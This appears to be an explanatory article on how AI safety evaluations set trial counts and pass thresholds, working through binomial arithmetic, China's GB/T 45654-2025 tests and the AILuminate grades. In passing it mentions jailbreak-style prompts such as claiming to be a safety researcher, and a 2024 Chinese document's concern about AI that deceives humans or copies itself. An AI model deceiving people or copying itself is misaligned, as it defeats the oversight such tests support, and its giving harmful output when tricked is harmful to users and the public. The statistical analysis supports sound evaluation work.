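# How AI evaluation standards choose trial counts and pass thresholds

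## What a trial count and a pass threshold determine

An AI evaluation tests a model on a set of questions or tasks and compares its score with a standard. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, standards bodies and regulators include them in their rules, and outside organisations use them to check developers' work. In many cases, the results determine whether the model may go ahead or first needs more work or stronger safeguards. Language models produce their answers partly at random, so a model may refuse a harmful request on one run and comply with it on another. A model that misbehaves once in a hundred runs can therefore complete a test without misbehaving. How often such a model passes depends on the trial count (how many times the test's designer chooses to run the model) and the pass threshold (how many bad results the designer allows).

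A trial is one scored run of a model on one test item, with nothing carried over from earlier runs. A test item is a question, prompt or task, and one item may get several trials. The trial count, n, is the total number of trials used to decide whether the model passes. A trial is a failure if it ends in the outcome the test is meant to detect, and a grader (a person, a program or another model) judges whether it did. The failure rate, p, is the true probability that any one trial will be a failure. The tester can't observe p directly, so they count the failures in n trials and pass the model if the count is no higher than the number of allowed failures, c. A standard may state its pass threshold as a score, such as 95 percent, but for a fixed n this is equivalent to setting c. Graders' mistakes distort the count, but their decisions are treated as correct in the basic arithmetic.

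A model whose failure rate is too high may still pass by luck. This is a false pass, and its probability is the false-pass rate. A model whose failure rate is acceptable may also fail by bad luck, which is a false alarm. If the number of trials stays the same, allowing fewer failures makes false passes less likely and false alarms more likely.

In a dangerous-capability test, which checks whether a model could do something like break into a computer network, the model passes by failing the tasks. A solved task is the "failure" that the test exists to catch, and p is the chance that one attempt solves it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, warns that when a strong model scores zero over many trials, the usual reason is a broken task and not an incapable model. In an ordinary coding test a zero lowers the model's score, so somebody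 will probably look into it, but in a dangerous-capability test the same broken task gives the model a pass.

### The chance of passing

Suppose that the test allows no failures. One trial comes out clean with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the others, the probabilities multiply, and the chance of n clean trials is

(1 − p)^n

With a failure rate of 1 percent, the probability of seeing no failures in 100 trials is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. Such a test has one failure on average, but the number varies from test to test.

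If the test allows some failures, the chance of passing is the sum of the chances of every count that still passes. Exactly k failures can fall among n trials in C(n, k) different ways, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and each of those ways has probability p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). So the chance of passing is

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k = 0, 1, …, c

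For c = 0 only the first term remains, and it is the formula above. The table gives the result for 100 trials.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing, no failures allowed | One allowed | Five allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 99.5% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 37% | 74% | 99.9% |
| 2% | 13% | 40% | 98% |
| 3% | 5% | 19% | 92% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 4% | 62% |
| 10% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 6% |

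In a 100-trial test, a model's chance of passing falls as its true failure rate rises. If no failures are allowed, the chance drops steeply from the start, so even a fairly good model may fail the test. If five are allowed, almost every model with a failure rate up to 2 percent passes, and the steep drop comes at higher rates. In both cases the chance falls gradually around the threshold. When a test requires 95 clean trials out of 100, a model with a true failure rate of exactly 5 percent passes 62 percent of the time, and one with a rate of 6 percent still passes 44 percent of the time. More trials make the drop steeper. With the same 95 percent threshold and 1,000 trials, the model with the 6 percent failure rate passes only about 10 percent of the time.

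Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of threshold in one robotics test. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, they had language models write control programs for a simulated two-armed robot and accepted a program only if it reached 95 percent success with no safety aborts, which are emergency stops by the monitoring software. In a 100-episode exam, that allows five task failures and no aborts. A program whose true success rate is exactly 95 percent would meet the success requirement 62 percent of the time, and one that aborts in 1 percent of episodes would meet the safety requirement 37 percent of the time. On the hardest task, every attempt scored between 78 and 95 out of 100 but had between 3 and 16 aborts. The zero-abort rule rejected all of these attempts, because their abort rates were high enough to show up in 100 episodes.

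### How many clean trials, and what they bound

A designer can also start from the false-pass rate and solve for the trial count. If a model with failure rate p should have no more than a 5 percent chance of passing a test with no allowed failures, then (1 − p)^n must be at most 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

which the designer rounds up. A failure rate of 5 percent needs 59 clean trials, 1 percent needs 299, and 0.1 percent needs 2,995. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, an analysis of tests that try to provoke harmful output, arrives at the same 299 and 2,995. Each tenfold drop in the failure rate multiplies the work by about ten, and no choice of wording in a standard gets around that.

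These are minimum trial counts, and a test that uses them can produce many false alarms, meaning it fails acceptable models. Suppose that a failure rate of 1 percent is unacceptable and 0.1 percent is fine. A test of 299 trials that allows no failures would fail a model at 0.1 percent about 26 percent of the time. Allowing one failure and raising the trial count to 473 keeps the false-pass rate at 5 percent for the worse model and cuts the false-alarm rate for the better one to 8 percent. Power analysis and engineering test plans balance these two error rates against the trial count in advance.

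After a test with no failures, the same formula yields an upper bound: the highest failure rate still compatible with the result. By the usual 95 percent convention, this is the rate at which a clean run would have had just a 5 percent chance. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, and ln(0.05) is −2.996, so the bound is about

3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If there are no failures in 100 trials, the bound is 3 percent (2.95 by the exact formula), and if there are none in 1,000, it is 0.3 percent. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule for more than 30 trials. Their paper was a reminder to surgeons who reported series of operations with no deaths or complications.

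For a 100-episode exam with no failures, Bai and colleagues give an upper bound of 3.6 percent on the true failure rate, while the rule of three gives 3 percent. The difference comes from the convention of using a two-sided 95 percent interval, which leaves 2.5 percent on each side. Because ln(0.025) is −3.69, the 3 in the rule becomes 3.7. Failures raise the bound quickly. One failure in 100 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 4.7 percent, and five in 100 with a rate of up to about 10 percent, yet a model with either result would pass a test with a 95 percent threshold.

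A 95 percent confidence level and a 95 percent pass threshold are separate choices that are easily confused. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for accepting or rejecting control software without seeing inside it, uses confidence to describe the uncertainty from a finite number of trials and the acceptable failure rate to reflect how much risk the user will bear. For example, 59 trials without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 percent, while 299 give the same confidence that it is below 1 percent.

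### Why a 5 percent false-pass rate is not a 5 percent chance of an unsafe model

The false-pass rate is the probability that a bad model passes. Someone about to release a model that has passed wants to know how likely it is that the model is bad, which also depends on what share of the models tested are bad.

Suppose a test has 299 trials and allows no failures, and every model has a failure rate of either 1 percent (bad) or 0.01 percent (good). A bad model passes 5 percent of the time and a good one 97 percent. If one model in ten is bad, then out of 1,000 models about 5 bad ones and 873 good ones pass, and the chance that a passing model is bad is about 0.6 percent. If nine in ten are bad, the same test, with the same false-pass rate, passes about 45 bad models and 97 good ones, and the chance is 31 percent.

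Kaur expresses this in odds. The odds that a model is bad after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the observed result for a bad model divided by its chance for a good one. The ratio depends on how far apart the two models' failure rates are. If a bad model fails 1 percent of the time and a good one 0.01 percent, 299 clean trials divide the odds by nearly 20. But when Kaur raises the good model's rate to 0.5 percent, it takes 138 clean trials to halve the odds and 458 to divide them by ten. How far the odds should fall depends on how harmful a mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as a needless delay would want the odds divided by a hundred, which takes 915 clean trials at Kaur's rates of 1 and 0.5 percent.

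Medical researchers have long argued about the starting odds. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a standard example in which 167 patients received a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging and none had a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the reaction rate at 1.8 percent. But the old agent caused reactions in only 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a doctor might reasonably expect the new one to be roughly similar. The paper expressed that expectation as a prior, meaning a probability distribution over the failure rate before the data come in, and found a 95 percent chance that the true rate was below 0.11 percent, about one-sixteenth of the rule-of-three bound. Common priors that supposedly carry no information gave very different answers from one another when there were zero events. An evaluator with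 good records of a model's predecessors could use them to build a prior in the same way, though its reliability would depend on how closely the models resemble each other.

### Related items carry less information

Every formula so far multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the trials are independent. GS and colleagues make simulated trials independent by resetting the environment before each episode and drawing new starting conditions and noise. Independence is harder to achieve with human testers. Kaur describes an expert who sends a model a hundred probes, basing each one on the last reply. Together the probes are one trial, so counting each probe as a trial inflates n a hundredfold.

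The more common trouble lies in the test set. Authors often write a few dozen templates and produce several variants of each, or ask several questions about one passage. A model that handles one variant safely will probably handle its siblings safely too, so they add less evidence than the same number of unrelated items. Survey statisticians have a standard correction. If items come in groups of m, and r is the correlation between the results of two items in the same group (0 if they have nothing to do with each other, 1 if they always fail or succeed together), then the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would carry as much information, is

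n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

For groups of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. A test of 300 items in 30 such groups therefore gives about as much information as 158 independent items, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a run with no failures rises from 1 percent to 1.9 percent. Kaur cautions that the correction is an approximation built for variances, so using the smaller number in the pass formula, (1 − p)^n, gives only a rough answer. For a model with a 1 percent failure rate, the formula gives a false-pass rate of 5 percent with 300 independent items and 20 percent with 158. The beta-binomial, which Kaur prefers and which lets the failure rate vary from group to group, gives 12 percent for the grouped test. Both 12 and 20 percent are more than double the rate a tester would expect by assuming the items are independent.

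Measured correlations within groups range from negligible to severe. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated r at about 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with many variants per template, and at about 0.04 for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects. Qiu then drew many tests of 100 mathematics problems and measured how much the score varied between them. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points with 100 different templates and 9.2 with 10 templates of 10 variants each. Confidence intervals that ignored the grouping were no wider with 10 templates, and those meant to contain the true score 95 percent of the time did so only 51 percent of the time. Even the weak correlation in the programming set reduced precision when many tasks came from few projects. A test of 40 tasks from two projects was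 about as precise as one of 26 tasks picked at random. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found a similar effect on a reading test with many questions per passage, where accounting for the groups tripled the standard error.

### More items or more repeats

Repeated runs of a single item are the extreme case of related items. A test with 1,000 trials may use 1,000 prompts once each or 100 prompts ten times each, and the two designs can give very different results. If a model always fails on 1 percent of possible prompts and never fails on the rest, a random choice of 1,000 prompts will miss all the bad ones about 4 times in 100,000, while a random choice of 100 will miss them 37 percent of the time. Running each of those 100 prompts ten times does not help, because the model gives the same result on every repeat. If a model instead fails 1 percent of the time on every prompt,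 the two designs are equally good. Testers seldom know beforehand which kind of model they have, so new prompts are the safer choice.

Miller splits the uncertainty in a score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from randomness in the answers. Repeating the questions shrinks only the second part. In Miller's worked example, where a model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, make the same split for AI agents, models that act through software tools. Enough repeats can measure a model's average on the test's tasks to any precision, but they don't reduce the uncertainty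 about tasks outside the test. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports that differences between items made up about 80 percent of the variance in one general-knowledge benchmark, which is a reason to spend most of a budget on new items.

Treating repeats as if they were new items is called pseudoreplication, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, counts it as a key statistical error. Readers of published safety results cannot always tell whether it has happened. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 harmful prompts, 1,640 responses in all, and reported that the model had given a response worse than a standard refusal in four cases. Four of 328 prompts implies a rate between 0.33 and 3.09 percent of prompts.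 But users receive individual responses, and readers cannot calculate the rate per response because the card does not give the number of bad responses among the 1,640.

Repeats are useful for checking whether an item that came out safe once does so reliably. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single runs of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, with the majority verdict over 20 runs of the same prompt and found 92.5 percent agreement. With three runs, agreement rose to 95 percent. A majority verdict is a lenient standard, since a prompt that draws a harmful reply in 9 of 20 runs still counts as safe. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) estimated failure rates instead. The estimates were near zero with a few samples per prompt and levelled off only after a moderate number.

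### One success in k attempts, or k in a row

Many results on AI agents come as a score called pass@k, which counts an item as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, independently, all k fail with probability (1 − s)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k

Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed, or s^k, whereas pass@k is the chance that at least one does. Anthropic's guide gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75 percent of the time, which gets three tasks in a row right only 42 percent of the time. Its pass@3 is 98 percent. A customer who wants a refund processed needs the agent to work every time, so pass^k is the relevant measure. For dangerous capabilities, pass@k is more informative because an attacker can usually try again. A model that solves a harmful task in 5 percent of attempts has a 40 percent chance of solving it at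 least once in ten. The zero-failure formula is also a form of pass^k, since it gives the chance that a model behaves well in all n trials.

Two agents that both succeed in half of all attempts across many tasks can have very different pass@k and pass^k scores. If the first has a 50 percent chance on every task, its pass@10 is 99.9 percent and its pass^10 is 0.1 percent. If the second always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, both of its scores are 50 percent at any k. The guide's remark that one score nears 100 percent and the other falls to zero by ten attempts applies only to the first agent.

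To estimate pass@k, testers usually run more than k attempts per task and calculate how often a random choice of k would include a success. With N attempts and S successes, the estimate is 1 − C(N − S, k) / C(N, k). *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which presents a benchmark of business tasks, applies this to 507 tasks with 20 trials each. The matching estimate of pass^k is zero whenever a task has fewer than k successes, so the paper uses (S/N)^k instead, which tends to be too high. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) says that many papers report only pass@1, too often from a single run, and rarely state how many runs they used.

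### From a failure rate to a number of failures

A failure rate of 0.1 percent sounds small, and for a system with few users it may be. The expected number of failures in use is the rate multiplied by the volume:

expected failures = p × number of uses

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does this conversion with failure rates from 9,000 responses per model and repeats it under three definitions of failure. The narrowest covers only harmful content, and the broadest also includes gibberish. Both the ranking of models by risk and the total number of failures can depend on the definition. The 9,000 responses came from 90 prompts, so they estimate the failure rate for those prompts far better than the rate for whatever people will actually type. Multiplying the rate by the volume of use makes sense only if the test items resemble the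 mix of inputs the system receives in use.

If a model fails at the same rate in deployment as in testing, a failure rate of 0.1 percent means about 1,000 failures a day at a million requests a day. At that volume, 299 trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 10,000 failures a day, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that bound to one a day would take about three million trials without a failure. A model with a true failure rate of one in a million would complete a 1,000-trial test without failing 99.9 percent of the time, but would still fail about once a day in deployment.

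## China's national standard for generative AI services

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025 specifies both a trial count and a pass threshold. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. Clause 5.2 requires that at least 90 percent of a model's sampled outputs contain none of 31 listed risks, and an appendix describes a test with at least 1,000 questions. The Chinese original is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), officially titled "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service" in English. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

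### Who has to meet it

The standard applies to anyone who provides generative AI services to the public, but it is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. According to *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies from the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau, the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services require providers of such services to carry out a safety assessment and file the service with the regulator. Providers apply through the provincial office to the Cyberspace Administration of China, which publishes a number for each service it accepts.

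The standard adds detail to the 2023 rules, which Bit Wise, in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, calls "relatively abstract". While the standard was still a draft, SESEC (2024), a European project that follows standardisation in China, explained that providers must assess their services against its requirements and submit the report when they file. The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, which has no legal force of its own. But Tech Jacks Solutions, a commercial site, points out that a recommended standard becomes obligatory in practice once the regulator relies on it.

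The Cyberspace Administration of China had accepted 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, including 133 in the previous two months, according to its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications call a model that someone else has filed, and their providers register with a local office instead. A model that passes the test by luck can therefore be used in many products.

The 2025 standard classes each result as compliant or non-compliant, but has no rule for how the regulator should treat a non-compliant service. Its predecessor was a February 2024 technical document, available in English as CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). That document let providers assess themselves or hire an outside assessor. A provider that missed a requirement could explain what it had done and how it planned to comply, and the overall conclusion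 would be that the service "partially" met the requirements.

### The three tests

Appendix A sorts the 31 risks into five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, promoting terrorism and spreading false information. Nine are types of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as those to privacy and health. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful content, apply to services with high safety needs, such as medical information. A newspaper report carried by Magzter describes an "ideological test" for chatbots, which fits the first group best.

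Appendix B describes three tests of a model's output. Each has its own bank of questions, from which the tester draws at random.

| Test | Minimum bank | Minimum per topic in the bank | Minimum draw | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 2,000 | 50 for each core-values or discrimination risk, 20 for each of the other 14 risks | 1,000 for human grading and 1,000 for automated grading | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks, in both checks |
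| Refusal | 500 | 20 for each of the 17 core-values and discrimination risks | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Over-refusal | 500 | 20 for each of 13 subjects | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Secondary summaries, such as the one by Tech Jacks Solutions, describe a test of 1,000 questions with a 90 percent threshold and a test of 300 refusal questions with a 95 percent threshold. These figures match the text of the standard, though the question counts are minimums. Press accounts can conflate the tests. 9to5Mac, retelling a Wall Street Journal report, mentions the 95 percent refusal rule alongside a test of 2,000 questions, but 2,000 is the minimum size of the content bank, and the refusal rule applies to questions from a different bank.

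A model could pass the other two tests by refusing every question, because it would produce no harmful content. It would then fail the over-refusal test by refusing all 300 of its questions. Those questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a model that refuses to discuss politics at all also risks failing.

In the content test, people grade one set of answers and software grades the other, using keywords or a classification model (a program that sorts content into categories). Providers must write down procedures and criteria for recognising each risk. The standard does not set how many people must judge each answer or how accurate the software must be. Grading errors can easily change the verdict. If graders miss a third of the bad answers, a service with a true failure rate of 15 percent appears to have a rate of 10 percent and passes about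 half the time.

Providers may also be able to train for the test. Clause 5.1 suggests that they build a bank of questions that provoke risky outputs, use it to improve the model and then test again. The standard does not require the content test to use different questions. If a provider trains its model on questions that later appear in the test, the score will overstate how safe the model is on new questions. Appendix B calls for updating the bank at least once a month, which helps if the provider tests the model on the new questions before training on them.

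### The same numbers in three versions

The requirements went through three published versions between February 2024 and April 2025. Their status changed, but the bank sizes, question counts and percentages in the table stayed the same.

The technical document of February 2024 set the 90, 95 and 5 percent limits as requirements in its main text and recommended sizes for the question banks. The draft standard of May 2024, which CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024) translates, moved all of these numbers to an appendix marked "for reference". The final version restored the 90 percent rule to the main text, in clause 5.2, but left the question counts and the two refusal limits in the appendix. Its main text requires a model to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others, but sets no percentage for either.

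The final standard therefore requires the pass threshold but only recommends the trial count. A note to clause 5.2 refers readers to the test method in the appendix, so most testers will probably use 1,000 questions. But with a smaller sample, passing is much weaker evidence of a low failure rate. A service with a true failure rate of 12 percent would pass a third of the time if a tester drew only 100 questions and allowed ten failures, compared with about 3 percent of the time with 1,000 questions and 100 allowed failures.

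The content test also changed. The two earlier versions had three checks, by people, keywords and a classification model, each with at least 1,000 questions and a 90 percent threshold. The final version combines the two automated checks into one. It keeps the May draft's requirement that the question bank cover every type of output and adds that it must cover every language the service supports, but the minimum size is still 2,000 questions. For a service that produces text and images in two languages, a minimum-size bank spread evenly would have 500 questions for each combination of output type and language, or about 16 per risk.

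None of the three versions gives a reason for any of the numbers. SESEC reports that the standards committee began with a technical document because companies urgently needed guidance, and that this format did not require an open call for drafters. Companies could ask questions in closed meetings and send comments by email, and a few foreign companies objected or disagreed strongly. Pilot trials based on companies' self-assessments followed in 2024, and the numbers did not change. The final standard lists Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek among its drafters. These companies presumably knew roughly how their own models would score, but nothing in the text shows whether this influenced the threshold.

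### What the thresholds let through

The 90 percent threshold allows 100 failures in exactly 1,000 questions, and the limits for the refusal and over-refusal tests each allow 15 failures in 300 questions. A model fails a question in the refusal test if it answers when it should have refused, and in the over-refusal test if it refuses when it should have answered. The table uses the binomial formula and assumes independent trials and perfect graders.

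| True failure rate | Chance of passing the content test | Chance of passing either refusal test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 5% | almost 100% | 57% |
| 7% | almost 100% | 10% |
| 8% | 99% | 3% |
| 9% | 88% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 53% | 0.1% |
| 11% | 17% | under 0.1% |
| 12% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 13% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

The content test is fairly precise at checking whether a service meets its 10 percent limit on failures. A service with a true failure rate of 11 percent wrongly passes 17 percent of the time, and one with a rate of 9 percent wrongly fails 12 percent of the time. If the true rate is below 8 percent or above 13 percent, chance rarely changes the result. For a service that only just passes, with 100 failures, the upper bound on the true failure rate is 11.7 percent.

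The test is lenient because it allows 100 failures, although 1,000 questions are enough for a much stricter rule. If the standard allowed only four failures, a service with a 1 percent failure rate would pass about 3 percent of the time. Under the actual rule, a service with a failure rate of 1 percent or 5 percent practically always passes.

Using both a human and an automated check could make the test stricter than the table indicates. If the two checks used independent samples and were equally accurate, a service that gives bad answers 11 percent of the time would have only about a 3 percent chance of passing both. But the standard does not require separate samples, and a keyword search that misses most bad answers makes the test very little stricter.

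The chance of passing also depends on the size of the bank. If the bank has exactly 2,000 questions, the draw covers half of it. A model that fails on 11 percent of the bank, and always responds to a given question in the same way, then passes about 9 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent in the table. The larger share makes the test a more precise measure only of performance on the bank itself. If the bank is a random sample of some wider range of questions, a model that fails on 11 percent of that range still passes 17 percent of the time.

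The standard does not limit how often a provider may draw new questions and try again, so providers can improve their chances of passing by repeating the test. A service that fails 11 percent of questions on average has a 52 percent chance of passing at least once in four attempts with independent draws.

### Averaging over the 31 risks

The 90 percent threshold applies to all the answers together. The standard sets a minimum number of questions in the bank for each risk, but no minimum score per risk. If the tester spreads 1,000 questions evenly across the 31 risks, each gets about 32. A service could then fail every question on three risks, about 97 in total, and still pass if it made almost no other mistakes. Failing a fourth risk the same way would bring the total to about 129, and the service would fail.

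A random draw from an evenly spread bank of 2,000 questions will sometimes include more than 100 on the three bad risks, so this service would pass about 70 percent of the time. But the bank need not be evenly spread. The minimums for the individual risks add up to 1,130 questions, so the bank's author can distribute the other 870 freely. If all 870 go to the core-values and discrimination risks, each of the other 14 risks makes up 1 percent of the bank. A service could then fail every question on nine of those 14 risks, including those on privacy and people's health, and still pass about 95 percent of the time.

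The refusal test partly makes up for this. If the refusal bank's questions are spread evenly across the 17 risks, each risk has about 29 questions, and about 18 of them appear in a draw of 300. A model that answers every question on one of these risks and refuses all the others passes about a fifth of the time. But if the bank has the minimum of 20 questions on that risk, the model passes about 95 percent of the time. The refusal bank does not have to cover privacy, health or intellectual property.

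Averaging also gives every failure the same weight, so an answer that promotes terrorism counts against a service no more than one that infringes a copyright.

A minimum score for each risk would stop a service from passing if it failed completely on one of them, but a strict minimum would cause many false alarms. Suppose that each risk had 32 questions and a service had to score 90 percent on every risk, which allows three failures per risk. A service with a 3 percent failure rate on every risk would, by chance, miss the minimum on at least one of the 31 risks in 37 percent of tests. A looser minimum would work better and require no additional questions. Allowing up to 16 failures out of 32 on each risk would still catch any service that fails completely on one, while a service with a 10 percent failure rate on every risk would almost never exceed the limit.

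### The case for a cheap minimum

The test identifies services that often produce prohibited content, and it takes little labor. At two minutes per answer, one person can grade 1,000 answers in about 33 hours, which is feasible even for a small company. The test also uses 1,000 different questions instead of repeating a few. The over-refusal limit prevents a provider from passing with a model that refuses nearly everything.

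A 10 percent failure rate in this test does not mean that one in ten users will see harmful content, because the questions in the bank target the listed risks and many real requests have nothing to do with them. The threshold also applies to model-generated content, which a note to clause 5.1 defines as the model's direct output before any other processing. The finished service may have filters that stop some of the bad answers.

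The standard also sets requirements for training data and for services already in use. Providers must reject a source of training data if more than 5 percent of the sampled content is illegal or harmful, and must filter all the data they use. Appendix B calls for a human check of at least 4,000 items, of which at least 96 percent must be acceptable, and an automated check of at least a tenth of the data, of which at least 98 percent must be acceptable. A data set with 5 percent bad items would pass the human check about 0.2 percent of the time. Once a service is running, the provider must screen what users type, suspend those who repeatedly enter prohibited content, employ staff to monitor the service, and reassess the model after important updates.

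These measures could reduce the failure rate considerably. A filter that caught nine in ten bad answers would cut a 10 percent failure rate to 1 percent. But the standard sets no minimum for how many bad answers a filter must catch, so its numbers do not limit the finished service's failure rate. In the introduction to its 2026 translation, CSET questions how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

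The design is much harder to justify for rare and severe harms. The technical document of February 2024 told providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive humans or copy itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It set no threshold for any of these, and the 2025 standard omits the passage. If a model gave usable instructions for a chemical weapon in one of its 1,000 answers and made no other mistakes, it would score 99.9 percent.

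## The AILuminate safety grades

AILuminate is an industry benchmark that grades chatbots by how often they give harmful responses. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium, developed it with the AI Verify Foundation, which belongs to a Singaporean government agency. The official test has 12,000 prompts, twelve times the minimum for China's content test. The top grade requires a failure rate below 0.1 percent, while the Chinese standard allows 10 percent. The other four grades have no fixed limits and depend on how a chatbot compares with small models that anyone can download.

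### From 12,000 prompts to five grades

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes an official test with 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazards, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and privacy. Half of the prompts ask for harmful content directly, and half use simple tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. The system answers each prompt once, in a separate conversation. MLCommons keeps these prompts secret so that developers can't train on them, and offers a second set of 12,000 for practice.

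A group of language models labels each response as violating or not violating a written policy. The score is the percentage of violating responses, taken over all 12,000 responses for the overall grade and over 1,000 for each hazard grade.

To set the lower grades, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring "accessible" systems (those with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights) and uses the worse of their two scores as the reference. The table gives the rule for each grade and, as an example, the limits for indiscriminate weapons from MLCommons' report on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, *English (US) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)*.

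| Grade | Rule | Failure rate on weapons prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Up to 0.5 times the reference | Up to 12.2% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times | 12.2% to 36.6% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times | 36.6% to 73.2% |
| Poor | 3 times or more | 73.2% or more |

These limits imply a reference score of 24.4 percent. The MLCommons report on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini has the same limits, so the reference score is the same for both systems.

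MLCommons released version 1.0 in December 2024 (AIwire, *Shining a Light on AI Risks*, 2024) and added French in version 1.1 two months later (insideHPC, *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*, 2025). The grade rules have stayed the same. In mid-2026 MLCommons still labelled the safety benchmark version 1.0 on its main page, next to a draft benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards.

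None of the 15 systems in the English results of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* reached Excellent. Four were Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. All 15 date from 2024. MLCommons' French results page also lists three systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, whose providers prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave out their results. If providers withhold results mainly when they expect a bad grade, the published grades will be better than those of the market as a whole.

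### Why a relative scale and a 99.9 percent goal

The relative scale goes back to a trial version. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) considered grading against a reference model as one of several options. In its example, a system with 25 percent unsafe responses is 1.25 times as unsafe as a reference with 20 percent. The paper noted that this approach was more complex than the alternatives and required someone to pick the reference. The v0.5 bands were looser, so a system with 3.5 times as many unsafe responses as the reference fell into the second-worst band, whereas version 1.0 would grade it Poor.

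Ghosh and colleagues wanted grades that reflect what well-tuned, widely available systems can achieve with present technology. Their definition of the reference guarantees that at least two accessible systems earn Good or better, so buyers who insist on Good always have a choice. They also expect the reference to improve over time and raise the standard for everyone. If all systems passed a fixed limit, or all failed it, buyers could not use it to tell which one is safer.

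To encourage progress, Ghosh and colleagues set the 0.1 percent limit beyond what current systems achieve, and they call it the "current ideal". They do not derive it from the harm a failure would cause or the number of failures society could accept.

Ghosh and colleagues intend the overall grade to help non-experts answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to release or buy a system, though MLCommons does not formally pass or fail systems. The natural pass mark is Good, which MLCommons describes in its FAQ as the "minimum acceptable level of safety" given the state of the art. On the English weapons prompts, a grade of Good allows a failure rate of up to 36.6 percent.

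### Reaching the top grade by luck

A score below 0.1 percent means at most 11 failures in 12,000 responses overall, or none in the 1,000 responses for a single hazard. The paper's table of grades, however, includes scores of exactly 0.1 percent, which would allow 12 failures overall and one per hazard. The difference hardly matters for the overall grade, but for a single hazard, allowing one failure doubles the chance that a system with a failure rate of exactly 0.1 percent gets Excellent. The figures below assume independent trials and a perfect grader.

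| True failure rate | Excellent overall, 11 failures allowed | Excellent on one hazard, none allowed | Excellent on one hazard, one allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | almost 100% | 90% | 99.5% |
| 0.05% | 98% | 61% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 46% | 37% | 74% |
| 0.15% | 5% | 22% | 56% |
| 0.2% | 0.3% | 14% | 41% |
| 0.3% | under 0.1% | 5% | 20% |
| 0.5% | under 0.1% | 0.7% | 4% |

The overall grade is a fairly reliable test of the 0.1 percent goal. A system with twice the permitted failure rate almost never gets Excellent, and one with half the permitted rate almost always does. The hazard grades are much less reliable because each uses a twelfth of the prompts. With no failures allowed, a system at twice the limit still gets Excellent 14 percent of the time, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a clean result is 0.3 percent, three times the goal. Lowering that bound to the goal would take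 three times as many prompts.

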